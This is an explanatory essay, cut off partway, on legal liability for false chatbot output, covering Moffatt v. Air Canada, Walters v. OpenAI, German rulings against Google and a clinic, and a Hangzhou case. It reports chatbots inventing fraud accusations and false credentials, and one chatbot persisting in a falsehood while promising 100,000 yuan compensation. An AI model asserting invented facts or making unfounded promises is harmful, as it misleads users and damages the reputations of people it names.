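# Legal responsibility for chatbot statements: Moffatt v. Air Canada, Walters v. OpenAI and the AI defamation suits

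## The parties, the two legal wrongs and what a claimant must prove

Legal responsibility for chatbot statements concerns who must pay compensation or stop the statements when a chatbot gives false information that harms a person or business. A chatbot is a program that answers typed questions in ordinary language. Companies put chatbots on shop websites, build similar programs into search engines, and sell general-purpose ones such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Courts have dealt with their mistakes since 2023. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia, ordered an airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation suit. In May 2026, a Munich court ordered Google to stop showing false AI-generated claims about a publishing house.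 *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes that ruling. In July 2026, the Delaware Superior Court let an activist's defamation suit go forward in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). The judges mostly applied rules much older than the technology, so this section starts with those rules.

### The four parties

A dispute of this kind can involve four parties. The developer is the company that builds the AI model or chatbot, such as OpenAI. The deployer is the company that offers a chatbot to the public under its own name, such as Air Canada. One company can be both, as Google is with the AI summaries above its search results. The user types the question and reads the reply, called the output. The person talked about appears in the output and may never have used the product.

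The law firm Haynes Boone gives an example that includes all the roles. A newspaper reporter asks an AI platform about a college football player. The output mentions a drunk-driving arrest, but the person arrested was a different player with the same name. The reporter prints it without checking, and the player sues the reporter, the newspaper and the platform, so a user who passes on an output can also become a defendant.

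### How a false statement arises without an author

Modern chatbots run on language models. A developer trains the model on a very large body of text, from which it learns which strings of words are likely, and then adjusts it with further training. The model uses those probabilities to generate each new reply. Normally nobody at the company writes the reply or reads it before the user does. People call a fluent but false reply a hallucination.

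Bad training text is only part of the reason chatbots make false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them OpenAI researchers, prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that errors would arise even if every training sentence were true. They compare generating text with an easier task, sorting candidate sentences into valid ones and errors. Any model that generates text can also be used to sort, by counting a sentence as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. So where sorting is hard, the model must also generate errors, at a rate of roughly twice the sorting error or more. Sorting is close to hopeless for facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. Whether an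 obscure person has ever faced a fraud charge seems to be a similar kind of fact.

Later training teaches models to answer "I don't know" to some extent. But most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, which also encourages guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to reply only if it was known, and got three different wrong dates.

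A developer could prevent false statements by making a model always answer "I don't know", but the model would be useless. For models that do answer, *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. If that is right, a court needs more evidence than the error itself to decide whether a company was careless.

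Older chatbots give replies that staff wrote in advance, so some chatbot errors come from those scripts. Air Canada never told the tribunal whether its chatbot worked this way.

### Negligent misrepresentation

Negligent misrepresentation means carelessly giving false information to someone who is owed care, reasonably relies on it and loses by it. Canadian courts take its requirements from the Supreme Court of Canada's *Queen v. Cognos Inc* (1993), and the Civil Resolution Tribunal applied the same five to Air Canada:

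1. The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care.
2. The defendant made a representation that was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. The defendant was negligent in making it.
4. The claimant relied on it, and it was reasonable to do so.
5. The claimant lost something as a result.

*Cognos* was about a job interview in which the company's interviewer discussed a computer project with an accountant, Douglas Queen, without mentioning that head office had not yet approved funding for it. Queen gave up a secure job and moved from Calgary to Ottawa, and within five months the company had cut the project back. The Supreme Court restored the trial judgment in Queen's favour. His employment contract allowed dismissal on a month's notice, but this made little difference because the wrong was what the company had told him before there was a contract.

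A duty of care must come from a relationship, and in *Moffatt* the relationship between a business and its customer was enough. The duty is to take reasonable care that one's representations are accurate, so a company that took such care and still got something wrong has a defence. The claimant must prove each element on the balance of probabilities, meaning it is more likely true than not. Damages aim to put the claimant where they would have been without the false information.

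### Defamation

Defamation is a false statement of fact, communicated to a third person, that damages someone's reputation. American states word the test differently, but a claimant generally has to show four things:

1. The defendant made a false and damaging statement of fact about the claimant.
2. The statement was published.
3. The defendant was at fault.
4. The claimant suffered harm, unless the law presumes it.

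In defamation law, "publication" means that the statement reached at least one person other than its subject, so a single user reading a chat window can be enough. "Fact" excludes pure opinion, however unpleasant.

The states differ most on what claimants must prove about harm. Delaware recognises defamation *per se*, so claimants need not prove particular financial losses for certain categories of statement. Tennessee does not presume damage, though its courts accept humiliation or emotional distress as proof of it.

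Canadian law favours claimants much more. *Summary of Defamation Law*, by Potts and Stoik, quotes the Supreme Court of Canada's list of what a claimant must prove: that the words would lower the claimant's reputation in a reasonable person's eyes, that they referred to the claimant, and that at least one person other than the claimant received them. Courts then presume that the words were false and caused damage, and the claimant does not have to show that the defendant was even careless. The defendant must prove a defence, such as truth. German law uses a different legal basis for similar cases. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains that a company can demand a court order against anyone who spreads false factual claims about it, because such claims infringe its "personality rights".

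The person who was told a falsehood brings a claim for negligent misrepresentation, while the person it was about brings a claim for defamation. A misled customer must show that they believed the chatbot's output and acted on it. The subject of a defamatory output knows that it is false, and the case depends on how other people would understand it.

The effect of a disclaimer, a notice telling users that outputs may be wrong, also depends on who sues. If a user sues, the company can argue that the notice made reliance unreasonable. A person the chatbot made statements about never agreed to the notice and may never have seen it, so it can count against them only indirectly, through its effect on readers or as evidence that the company took care.

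### Negligence, actual malice and who has to prove which

The lower level of fault is negligence, which means that the defendant failed to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. The higher level is actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite its name, it has little to do with spite. The U.S. Supreme Court created the actual malice rule in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) for public officials who sue over criticism of their official conduct, and later extended it to public figures. The Court worried that critics would keep quiet if they had to guarantee every fact.

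*Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) shows how much the two levels of fault differ. A magazine described Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, as a "Communist-fronter" and implied that he had a criminal record. The managing editor had made no effort to check. An appeals court ruled for the magazine because reckless disregard requires more than a failure to investigate; the publisher must have been highly aware that the story was probably false. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with that reading of actual malice but reversed because Gertz, as a private person, did not have to prove actual malice.

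The Court gave two reasons for treating private people differently. They are less able than public figures to get a hearing when they answer a lie, and, unlike most public figures, they have not sought out attention and the risks that come with it. States may therefore let them win on a lower standard such as negligence, but must require some fault. A private claimant who proves only negligence can recover for actual injury, which includes distress and damaged standing, but cannot get presumed or punitive damages.

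A person can be a public figure through general fame, or only for a particular controversy they have joined. Either way, they must prove actual malice by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities. According to the Delaware Superior Court, a claimant suing a company must show that the individuals responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. This requirement is difficult to apply when a machine wrote the statement and no employee saw it.

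### What each kind of ruling decides

The courts ruled at different stages of their cases, and it is easy to read too much into the early rulings.

A motion to dismiss is a defendant's request to throw out the case based on the complaint alone. The judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides whether they could support a claim. Delaware's threshold is especially low because the claimant's success need only be possible. If the motion fails, the case moves on to discovery, in which the parties exchange documents and question witnesses. When discovery begins, neither side has proved anything. *Starbuck* had reached only this stage with the July 2026 ruling.

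Summary judgment comes later, usually after discovery, when one side argues that the evidence leaves nothing for a trial to settle. Under the test the Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025) set out in *Walters*, the judge may grant it only if no genuine dispute about an important fact remains and the law favours the party asking. The same court refused to dismiss the suit in January 2024 but gave OpenAI summary judgment in May 2025, so surviving a motion to dismiss is a poor guide to who will win.

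A preliminary injunction is an urgent, temporary order, typically to stop doing something while the full case is pending. German courts grant one on a lower standard of proof, according to Willkie's *Introduction to German Civil Procedure* (2023). The Munich order against Google is a preliminary injunction. A Hamburg court issued another in September 2025 against xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*. TCI Law notes that the Munich order remains provisional until a court reviews it in main proceedings, unless Google accepts it as final.

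*Moffatt* was a final decision on the evidence, though it came from a small-claims tribunal that worked from written submissions and held no oral hearing.

### One conversation, two claims

Marram Lighting, an invented shop, has put a developer's chatbot on its website under the shop's name. The shop gives refunds for 14 days. Dana, who is fitting out a café, asks the chatbot how long she has to return a lamp, because the room won't be ready for a month. The chatbot's answer is 60 days. She buys the lamp for $400 and tries to return it on day 35, but the shop refuses. She can resell it for $250.

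Dana's claim is for negligent misrepresentation. The shop owed her a duty of care because it sold her the lamp, and the information it gave her was wrong. Whether the shop was negligent depends on what it did to make sure the chatbot was accurate, such as testing its answers on refunds or following up earlier complaints. Dana relied on the chatbot's answer when she decided to buy, and it's hard to see why a customer should distrust a shop's own account of its refund policy. She would have waited if she had been given the right answer, so her loss is $150. A claim against the developer would be harder, because she bought nothing from it and would need some other basis for a duty of care.

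Later in the same chat, Dana asks who makes the glass shades. The output names Peter Lund and includes the false statement that a court convicted him of fraud. Dana had been about to order $3,000 of shades directly from Lund, but she now goes elsewhere.

Lund can't sue for negligent misrepresentation, because nobody told him anything and he relied on nothing, but he can sue for defamation. The accusation is factual, false, damaging and about him, Dana read it, and he lost an order. If Lund had typed the question himself and been the only reader, there would have been no publication. As a private person in the United States, he would typically have to prove negligence. If he were a well-known campaigner on trade fraud, he would probably need clear and convincing evidence that someone responsible at the company knew the accusation was false or strongly suspected it. His case would then look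 hopeless if nobody there had ever heard of him, but much better if he had sent the shop a screenshot of the same accusation a week earlier and the shop had done nothing. In Canada he would not have to prove fault.

Both claims assume that the company made the statement. Dana has to show that the shop gave her the 60 days, and Lund that the shop or the developer accused him, although no person at either company wrote the words. So a court must first decide whose statement an output is. In a defamation case, it must then decide whether the output counts as a statement of fact and whether the company was at fault. The last, more philosophical question is whether anyone asserted the falsehood, that is, put it forward as true and was answerable for it, or whether a company can owe money for a statement that nobody asserted.

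## Whose statement it is: when courts attribute chatbot output to a company

### Moffatt and the idea of a separate chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. According to the reply, a customer who had already travelled could get the reduced rate by sending a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another Air Canada page. Under the policy on that page, the airline did not accept requests for the reduced rate after the trip.

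Moffatt bought both tickets at the ordinary price and applied for the refund on 17 November. Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails until February 2023, when an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link, and the airline still refused to pay.

Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the Civil Resolution Tribunal, wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". The separate-entity argument is therefore Rivers's interpretation of Air Canada's position. The argument as he reports it was broader, because it would also have excused the airline for anything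 its human staff told customers. Employers are ordinarily liable for what employees say in the course of their work, so the argument should have failed even if Moffatt had been dealing with a human employee.

Rivers reasoned briefly that a chatbot, though interactive, is still part of the company's website, and that the company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. He found that Air Canada had not explained why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of the site against another. He found Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot reasonable and accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price. The airline also relied on its tariff, the document that sets out its contract terms, but it never produced the relevant part, so that defence failed too.

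By the tribunal's count Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 and should have paid $979.48, which gave damages of $650.88. Interest and tribunal fees brought the order to $812.02. (There are two slips in the addition. The tribunal's own line items come to $1,640.36 paid and $969.48 due, so Moffatt seems to have received $20 too little.)

This is a weak basis for a general rule. Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal, and nobody told Rivers what kind of chatbot it was. If staff wrote the bereavement reply in advance, *Moffatt* is just a case about a badly worded web page, and attributing the words to Air Canada is trivial. The finding of carelessness also has little support. Rivers had no evidence of how the airline had tested or maintained the chatbot, and the reasons he gives after that finding are mostly about whether a customer should have looked elsewhere. Five days after the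 decision, in a mailing-list message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the private-law scholar Steve Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem "only rather superficially". That seems fair, although a fuller analysis might well have reached the same result.

### A clinic that blamed the algorithm

A German court has since dealt with a company that argued the point properly. Aesthetify offers cosmetic treatments, and its managing directors call themselves Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025, someone asked the chatbot on the company's website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It answered yes and offered to book an appointment. In response to two more questions, it said they held two other specialist titles, neither of which exists. Both men are doctors, but neither has completed specialist training. A consumer association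 sued under German unfair competition law, which prohibits businesses from misleading customers about their qualifications.

Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, so no human decided what any particular reply would say. The company said it had no reason to expect the error, because a contractor had built the chatbot using only the clinic's own web pages and FAQs, which contained nothing false about the directors.

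The Higher Regional Court of Hamm (OLG Hamm) rejected all of this on 12 May 2026. It held that a company's "conduct" includes what the company does by technical means. In 2021 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had already treated a program's assembly of contracts from users' answers as the act of the business behind it. The Hamm judges conceded that the contract program had used passages written by people, while the chatbot perhaps had not. They thought this made no difference, because in both cases the company decided to offer the program to its customers and nobody decided on the individual reply.

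The court also relied on Aesthetify's control over the chatbot. When the warning letter arrived, the company switched the chatbot off. It then had the chatbot instructed to respond neutrally to questions containing the German word for "specialist", and added a filter that deleted the word from replies. The false titles then stopped, which the court took as proof that the company had had enough control all along.

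The ability to filter out one word after a complaint is weaker evidence of control than it looks, because the filter does nothing to prevent the next error, which might concern a price or a drug. The court also reasoned that, even if foresight mattered, people considering a cosmetic procedure will obviously ask about the doctor's qualifications, so the company should have made sure before launch that the chatbot answered correctly. That reasoning works for predictable questions, but the court left open whether a company is also responsible when a user provokes a false reply with a leading question.

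Aesthetify also tried a version of the separate-party defence. German law limits the liability of businesses that merely create an opportunity for others to break the rules, as an online marketplace does for its sellers. OLG Hamm ruled that the chatbot was not a third party, so the breach was Aesthetify's own. The court also rejected the argument that consumers know chatbots make mistakes. The judges said that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted them. They cite no evidence for the first claim, but the second is hard to dispute. The court ordered Aesthetify to stop using the titles and to pay 260 euros towards the cost of the warning letter.

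### When a search engine writes its own answer

While a clinic's chatbot describes the clinic itself, Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, can be about anyone, and Google says that the information comes from other people's websites. The source is important in German law because the operator of an ordinary search engine is only indirectly responsible for what the engine finds, and has to act only once someone has notified it of an obvious violation.

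In the case before Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), Google suggested the German word for "scam" when a user entered a publishing house's name. The overview for that search began with "Yes" and went on to describe subscription traps, changing company names and customers who paid but got nothing. It had confused the publishers with other businesses. The first source it linked to was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers. The publishers complained to Google on 2 February 2026, first by letter and email, then through Google's online form. Eight days later, a search still produced a similar text.

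The court held Google directly responsible on 28 May, for reasons that build on one another:

- The overview did more than list results. It answered the question in its own words, under its own headings, with advice on what to do, and it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.
- Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence it and its algorithms. Google cannot easily investigate a stranger's website, but it can compare an overview with the pages the overview draws on.
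- Search engines enjoy lenient treatment because the internet would be unusable without them. People can manage without AI Overviews, since the ordinary links are still there.
- The publishers could not sue the linked websites, because those websites had never made the accusation. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would answer for a false claim that took some checking to disprove.

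The last of these seems the most important because it does not depend on how much an overview resembles an article. A hallucination has no other author for the victim to pursue, as there would be with an ordinary search result.

Google's lawyers also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. LG München I compared the overview to a newspaper headline, for which a publisher can be liable even if the article would correct it. The overview was complete on its own and carried no warning that it might be unreliable. The judges added that an overview would be of little use if everyone had to check every link. A warning might not have changed the result, since the court's general point was that a speaker remains liable for a false claim even when readers could disprove it.

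The ruling is somewhat narrower than headlines suggest. The judges said Google might be required to check an overview only after a complaint, but they did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained. They also refused two of the publishers' requests, one about an alleged link to a debt collector that the publishers had not disproved and the other about a sentence that appeared in neither overview. The court treated the overviews as Google's own statements but gave the opinions in them little free-speech protection, because an algorithm had produced those opinions and they did not express any person's conviction.

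Four days later a Berlin court reached a different result about the same product. A perfume distributor complained that AI Overviews used its brands to point people to cheap imitations. *KI Flash* (2026), by the law firm SKW Schwarz, explains that the judges saw the overviews as a search format and refused to treat Google as using the trademarks itself. Every statement in the overviews had a link to a matching search result, and Google sells no perfume. SKW Schwarz thinks the two decisions are compatible, and this seems right. The Berlin overviews stayed close to their sources, and using a trademark in one's own advertising is a different legal question from making a false accusation. Still, the contrast counts against the broadest reading of the Munich decision, Vetrugno's conclusion that a business must now answer for whatever its generative AI tells the public, because the Munich judges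 relied heavily on what the overview in that case had added.

Both German cases may continue. Google said in June that it would appeal the Munich order, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). In the Hamm case, the court gave permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not final as of June. Permission does not mean that Aesthetify has appealed. If it does, its case could settle more than Google's, because under German procedure preliminary injunction cases like Google's cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice.

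### The promise of 100,000 yuan

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China ruled for the company in December 2025, in a case that became widely known the following month. The court has not published the judgment, so the details come from its summary and from reports. A man named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that doesn't exist. When Liang objected, the chatbot repeated the claim and added that he would receive 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. After he supplied the university's own admissions information, it admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

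Liang argued first that the company had to honour the promise. In Chinese law a promise binds only if it is a "declaration of intent", an expression of the will to take on a legal obligation. The court held that an AI cannot make one because it is not a legal person. As CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) explains, the court also refused to treat the chatbot as the company's agent, representative or messenger. The company had not used it to communicate an offer of compensation, and Liang could not reasonably take a randomly generated promise as a commitment. 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in a Zhejiang legal newspaper, gives another reason: the company had never indicated that it was willing to be bound by what the chatbot generated.

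Liang also argued that the false information had misled him. The court responded by asking whether the company had been careless, not by attributing the information to someone else. Liang would have preferred product liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable without fault, but the court classified the chatbot as a service. It reasoned that such a service has no fixed purpose or workable quality standard, and that its provider can't foresee or control everything it generates. The judges also worried about holding back the AI industry.

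The company therefore had to take reasonable care, which the court divided into three duties. A provider must strictly screen out content prohibited by law. It must tell users prominently that outputs may be wrong, with specific warnings where important interests are at stake. It must also use standard industry techniques to improve accuracy. This company had put notices on its welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the program looks up documents before composing a reply. CTILS notes that the court would expect more of services in fields such as healthcare or psychological counselling.

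Liang would have lost anyway. He said he had missed a chance to apply to the university but gave no evidence of it, and the court found that the false information about the campus had not materially affected his decisions. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

### What separates the outcomes

Three of these courts attributed the chatbot's output to the company, and the fourth, the Hangzhou court, refused to do so only for the chatbot's promise. There are good reasons to treat a promise differently, because a contract generally requires that the company intended to be bound, or at least gave that impression, while a false statement can mislead people whatever the company meant by it. When the chatbot of Marram Lighting, the invented shop, told Dana she had 60 days to return a lamp, it described a policy that a shop might well have. If it had offered her $10,000 for any mistake,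 she could hardly have believed that the shop meant it. In *Moffatt*, the chatbot likewise described a refund procedure, and the tribunal never had to decide whether the description contractually bound Air Canada.

Where the chatbot appears also matters. A customer who asks an airline about its fares is asking the one party certain to know the answer, and the airline can list likely questions and test them. A general-purpose assistant receives questions about everything, so it is harder to call a particular error careless and less reasonable for the user to rely on the answer without checking. The output is still the company's own statement, however, as the Munich ruling against Google shows.

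The remedy sought probably explains the most. The two German claimants wanted the false statements to stop, and German law requires neither fault nor proof of financial loss for such an order. Moffatt and Liang wanted compensation, so each had to show that the company had been careless and that this had cost him money. Moffatt could point to two tickets and a price difference, but Liang had no proven loss. If the university had sued to stop the chatbot from inventing campuses, the company's notices and technical precautions would have been a much weaker defence, at least under the German approach. Fault does matter later in Germany, because OLG Hamm threatened a fine of up to 250,000 euros only for a culpable breach of its order.

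### Two American rules on shifting responsibility

A California statute, AB 316, addresses the separate-party defence. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. It would rule out the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada, and much of Aesthetify's argument about statistical probabilities.

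The law does not make companies liable for every error, however. A claimant still has to prove the ordinary elements of the claim, and the defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly at fault. Although a company can no longer use "the AI did it" as a defence, it can often rely on the same facts to argue that it could not have foreseen the output. The law would not affect the Hangzhou company's main defence, that it had taken proper care.

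Section 230, a federal law from 1996, might offer companies a stronger defence. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by "another information content provider", so people generally can't sue a social network over a user's post. The immunity does not cover content that the service is even partly responsible for creating or developing. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers text that a chatbot generates.

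The best case for immunity comes from older search disputes. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search preview showed the words "indecency with a child" next to a man's name because two unrelated court cases were listed one after the other in a legal digest. A federal appeals court held that Google was immune because it had done no more than automatically shorten someone else's text. The argument for chatbots is that a language model also works from other people's writing, and writes only when a user asks it to.

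*Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) supports the other side. A flat-sharing site lost its immunity for a questionnaire that made users state their sex and sexual orientation, because the site had helped to create the allegedly unlawful content. It kept its immunity for what users wrote in an open comment box. A model that composes a new sentence contributes far more to the content than a questionnaire does. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not cover generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same in a non-binding remark during argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023.

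Section 230 immunity is plausible when a chatbot accurately repeats a false claim from a web page, because the victim can still sue the page's author. It is much less plausible for a hallucination. Section 230 protects a service on the assumption that someone else provided the information. If nobody did, immunity would leave the victim with no one to sue, a gap that troubled the Munich judges. If courts did extend immunity that far, AB 316 could not help the victim, because federal law overrides inconsistent state law. OpenAI did not need Section 230 to defeat Mark Walters, the radio host who sued it in Georgia, because the court ruled for OpenAI under defamation law.

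## Defamation: whether the output counts as fact and whether the company was at fault

On 3 May 2023, Frederick Riehl, editor of the gun-rights news site AmmoLand.com, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation had just filed against Robert Ferguson, the attorney general of Washington State. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and already had its press release, with a link to the complaint.

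OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes Riehl's chats step by step. He first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new chat, pasted in the link and asked for a list of the accusations. The reply was that ChatGPT had no internet access and could not read documents. Riehl kept trying and eventually got a summary that accused Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money as its treasurer and chief financial officer.

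Walters is a radio host who calls himself "the loudest voice in America fighting for gun rights", and an old friend of Riehl's. Walters had never held either post, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. ChatGPT also generated the full text of a complaint in an invented case, *Gottlieb v. Walters*. Riehl checked with Alan Gottlieb, the foundation's founder, and knew within about 90 minutes that the story was false. The ABA Journal reported that Riehl never published it. Walters sued OpenAI a month later. On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on three grounds, each sufficient on its own.

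### What a reasonable reader would make of it

In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the claimant. This requirement usually protects jokes and fiction. AEI, a Washington think tank, gives the example of the preacher Jerry Falwell, who sued *Hustler* magazine over a parody in which he had sex with his mother in an outhouse. The jury rejected his libel claim because no reasonable reader would have taken the parody as fact.

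Cason asked how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood the output, given "time for reflection". According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, she relied on ChatGPT's statements that it could not open the link and that its knowledge ended before the lawsuit began, and on the warning about inaccurate output in OpenAI's terms of use. She also relied on the fact that Riehl could compare the output with the real complaint and had seen "flat-out fictional" answers before. She found that Riehl had not believed the accusation.

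That last finding is shaky. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) quotes Riehl's testimony that the output was "very convincing" and his statement, "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". Riehl also testified that he had not believed ChatGPT's message that it lacked internet access, because its other replies suggested otherwise. A judge is supposed to leave genuine conflicts of evidence to a jury, and this looks like one. The ruling can stand without the finding only if a reasonable person in Riehl's place would not have taken the output as fact.

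The reasoning on that point also has a gap. According to Cason, a reasonable user would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it". But people verify an accusation because they think it might be true. Nobody who understood the Falwell parody would have needed to check it. A reader who thinks an accusation may well be true already thinks less of the person, and will continue to if they never check.

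Walters makes a similar argument in his brief, calling ChatGPT "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who admits to not knowing whether a story is true and tells it anyway. In American law, people who pass on a rumour can be liable even if they call it a rumour. The brief also cites *Smith v. Stewart* (2008), in which a Georgia appeals court held that calling a book a novel does not protect passages that readers could reasonably take as facts about a real person. Walters added that OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a research tool. In an earlier brief, which the law professor Eugene Volokh posted on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, Walters's side pointed out that OpenAI tells users to check ChatGPT's statements, and that Riehl had done so.

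The comparison with gossip leaves out how specific some of the warnings were. If a neighbour says "I haven't read the letter and I have no way of reading it" and then recites what it says, the listener has very good reason to disregard what follows. Riehl was in roughly that position. This supports the result in *Walters*, but would not support a rule that a general notice at the bottom of the screen is enough.

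In the blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, law professor Goldman writes that if disclaimers are sufficient to defeat liability, "this litigation genre is moot", because any company can add one. The order doesn't have to be read that broadly, since Cason relied on both the disclaimers and what Riehl knew. The Munich court that ruled against Google took nearly the opposite view, that a speaker remains liable for a false claim even when readers could disprove it.

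### Why releasing a fallible model was not negligent

Cason also held that OpenAI was not at fault. To prove negligence in a defamation case, a claimant has to show what a reasonable publisher in the defendant's position would have done, and that the defendant did less. Walters had no evidence of either. OpenAI's expert, Christopher White, reported that the company had "gone to great lengths" to reduce hallucinations, partly by training its models with human feedback, and Walters did not rebut this. In his brief, he argued only that negligence was normally a question for a jury and that OpenAI had not disputed that it was negligent, though OpenAI had done so in a separate section of its memorandum.

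Walters's remaining argument was that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it hallucinates. Judge Cason replied that this would be strict liability, or liability regardless of how careful the defendant was. Every developer knows that its model will sometimes generate false statements. If that knowledge alone were negligence, a developer that spent a year reducing errors would be as liable for the same false output as one that did nothing. Newspapers also know that they will print some errors, and courts do not consider them negligent for publishing at all.

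This seems right, but it only answers the broadest version of the argument. A better-prepared claimant could have argued that a careful developer would stop a model from summarising a document right after displaying a message that it could not read it. Or they could have pointed to training that rewards guessing over answering "I don't know", which Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI described later in 2025. Both arguments compare what OpenAI did with an alternative it had, as a negligence argument is supposed to. They might still fail if the alternative turned out to be impractical or to make the product much worse.

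Goldman raises another problem with measuring a company against its industry. OpenAI is so large that it "essentially sets its own industry standard", and it will probably always meet that standard, while smaller developers may not.

### General and specific knowledge

Cason also found that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights, so he had to prove actual malice. By his own account, his radio programme reaches 1.2 million people in each 15-minute segment. Walters objected that there had been no public controversy about embezzlement at the foundation until ChatGPT invented one. He argued that the Enron scandal was a controversy about fraud, even though Enron traded energy. This is a decent objection, but it could not have changed the result, because he had failed to prove even negligence.

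Walters argued that OpenAI's warnings showed actual malice, because a company that constantly tells users its product makes things up is plainly aware that it is spreading falsehoods. Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI "had any way of knowing" that the output Riehl received would probably be false. Actual malice requires knowledge or doubt about the particular statement, so knowing that a product sometimes produces false statements is not enough. She treated the warnings as evidence of care instead.

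### Damages, and a company that says it lost customers

The third ground was damages. Walters admitted under oath that the output had not harmed him and that he was not seeking compensation for actual losses. He argued that the law should presume damage from a false accusation of crime, but Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) explains that his admission rebutted any such presumption. He could not get punitive damages either, because he had not first requested a correction or retraction, as Georgia law requires. Walters argued that a request would have been pointless because Riehl already knew the truth and OpenAI could not retract in one chat what ChatGPT had generated in another. Goldman thinks Walters should have dropped the case as soon as he admitted that he had suffered no damage.

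Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 because an AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued Wolf River for deceptive practices. According to Quinn Emanuel, Wolf River alleges that customers cancelled contracts worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, and it claims between $110 million and $210 million in damages.

The readers also differed, since a homeowner considering solar panels knows nothing about the company's legal history and has no court document to check the overview against. The overview also cited sources, which made it look reliable, although Wolf River says they did not support the claim. If the court treats Wolf River as a private claimant, the company will generally need to show no more fault than negligence to recover actual losses. It will still have to prove that customers left because of the overview, and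 it is claiming far more than the cancelled contracts were worth.

In January 2026, a federal court sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts. It was still in pre-trial when Quinn Emanuel wrote about it, some time before late July 2026, so the plaintiff's claims remain allegations.

### Starbuck and the chatbot's admissions

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, first sued Meta. He alleged that Meta's AI had generated false claims that he took part in the US Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 and denied the Holocaust, and that Meta had failed to correct them after repeated complaints. The case settled in August 2025 without a ruling on that theory. Meta reportedly agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI.

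He sued Google in October 2025, and the Delaware Superior Court had to accept his allegations as true when it ruled on 24 July 2026. In December 2023, he found that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, falsely tied him to a white supremacist. He complained on X, tagging Google's chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024, the employee wrote that she had tried to help him without success and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

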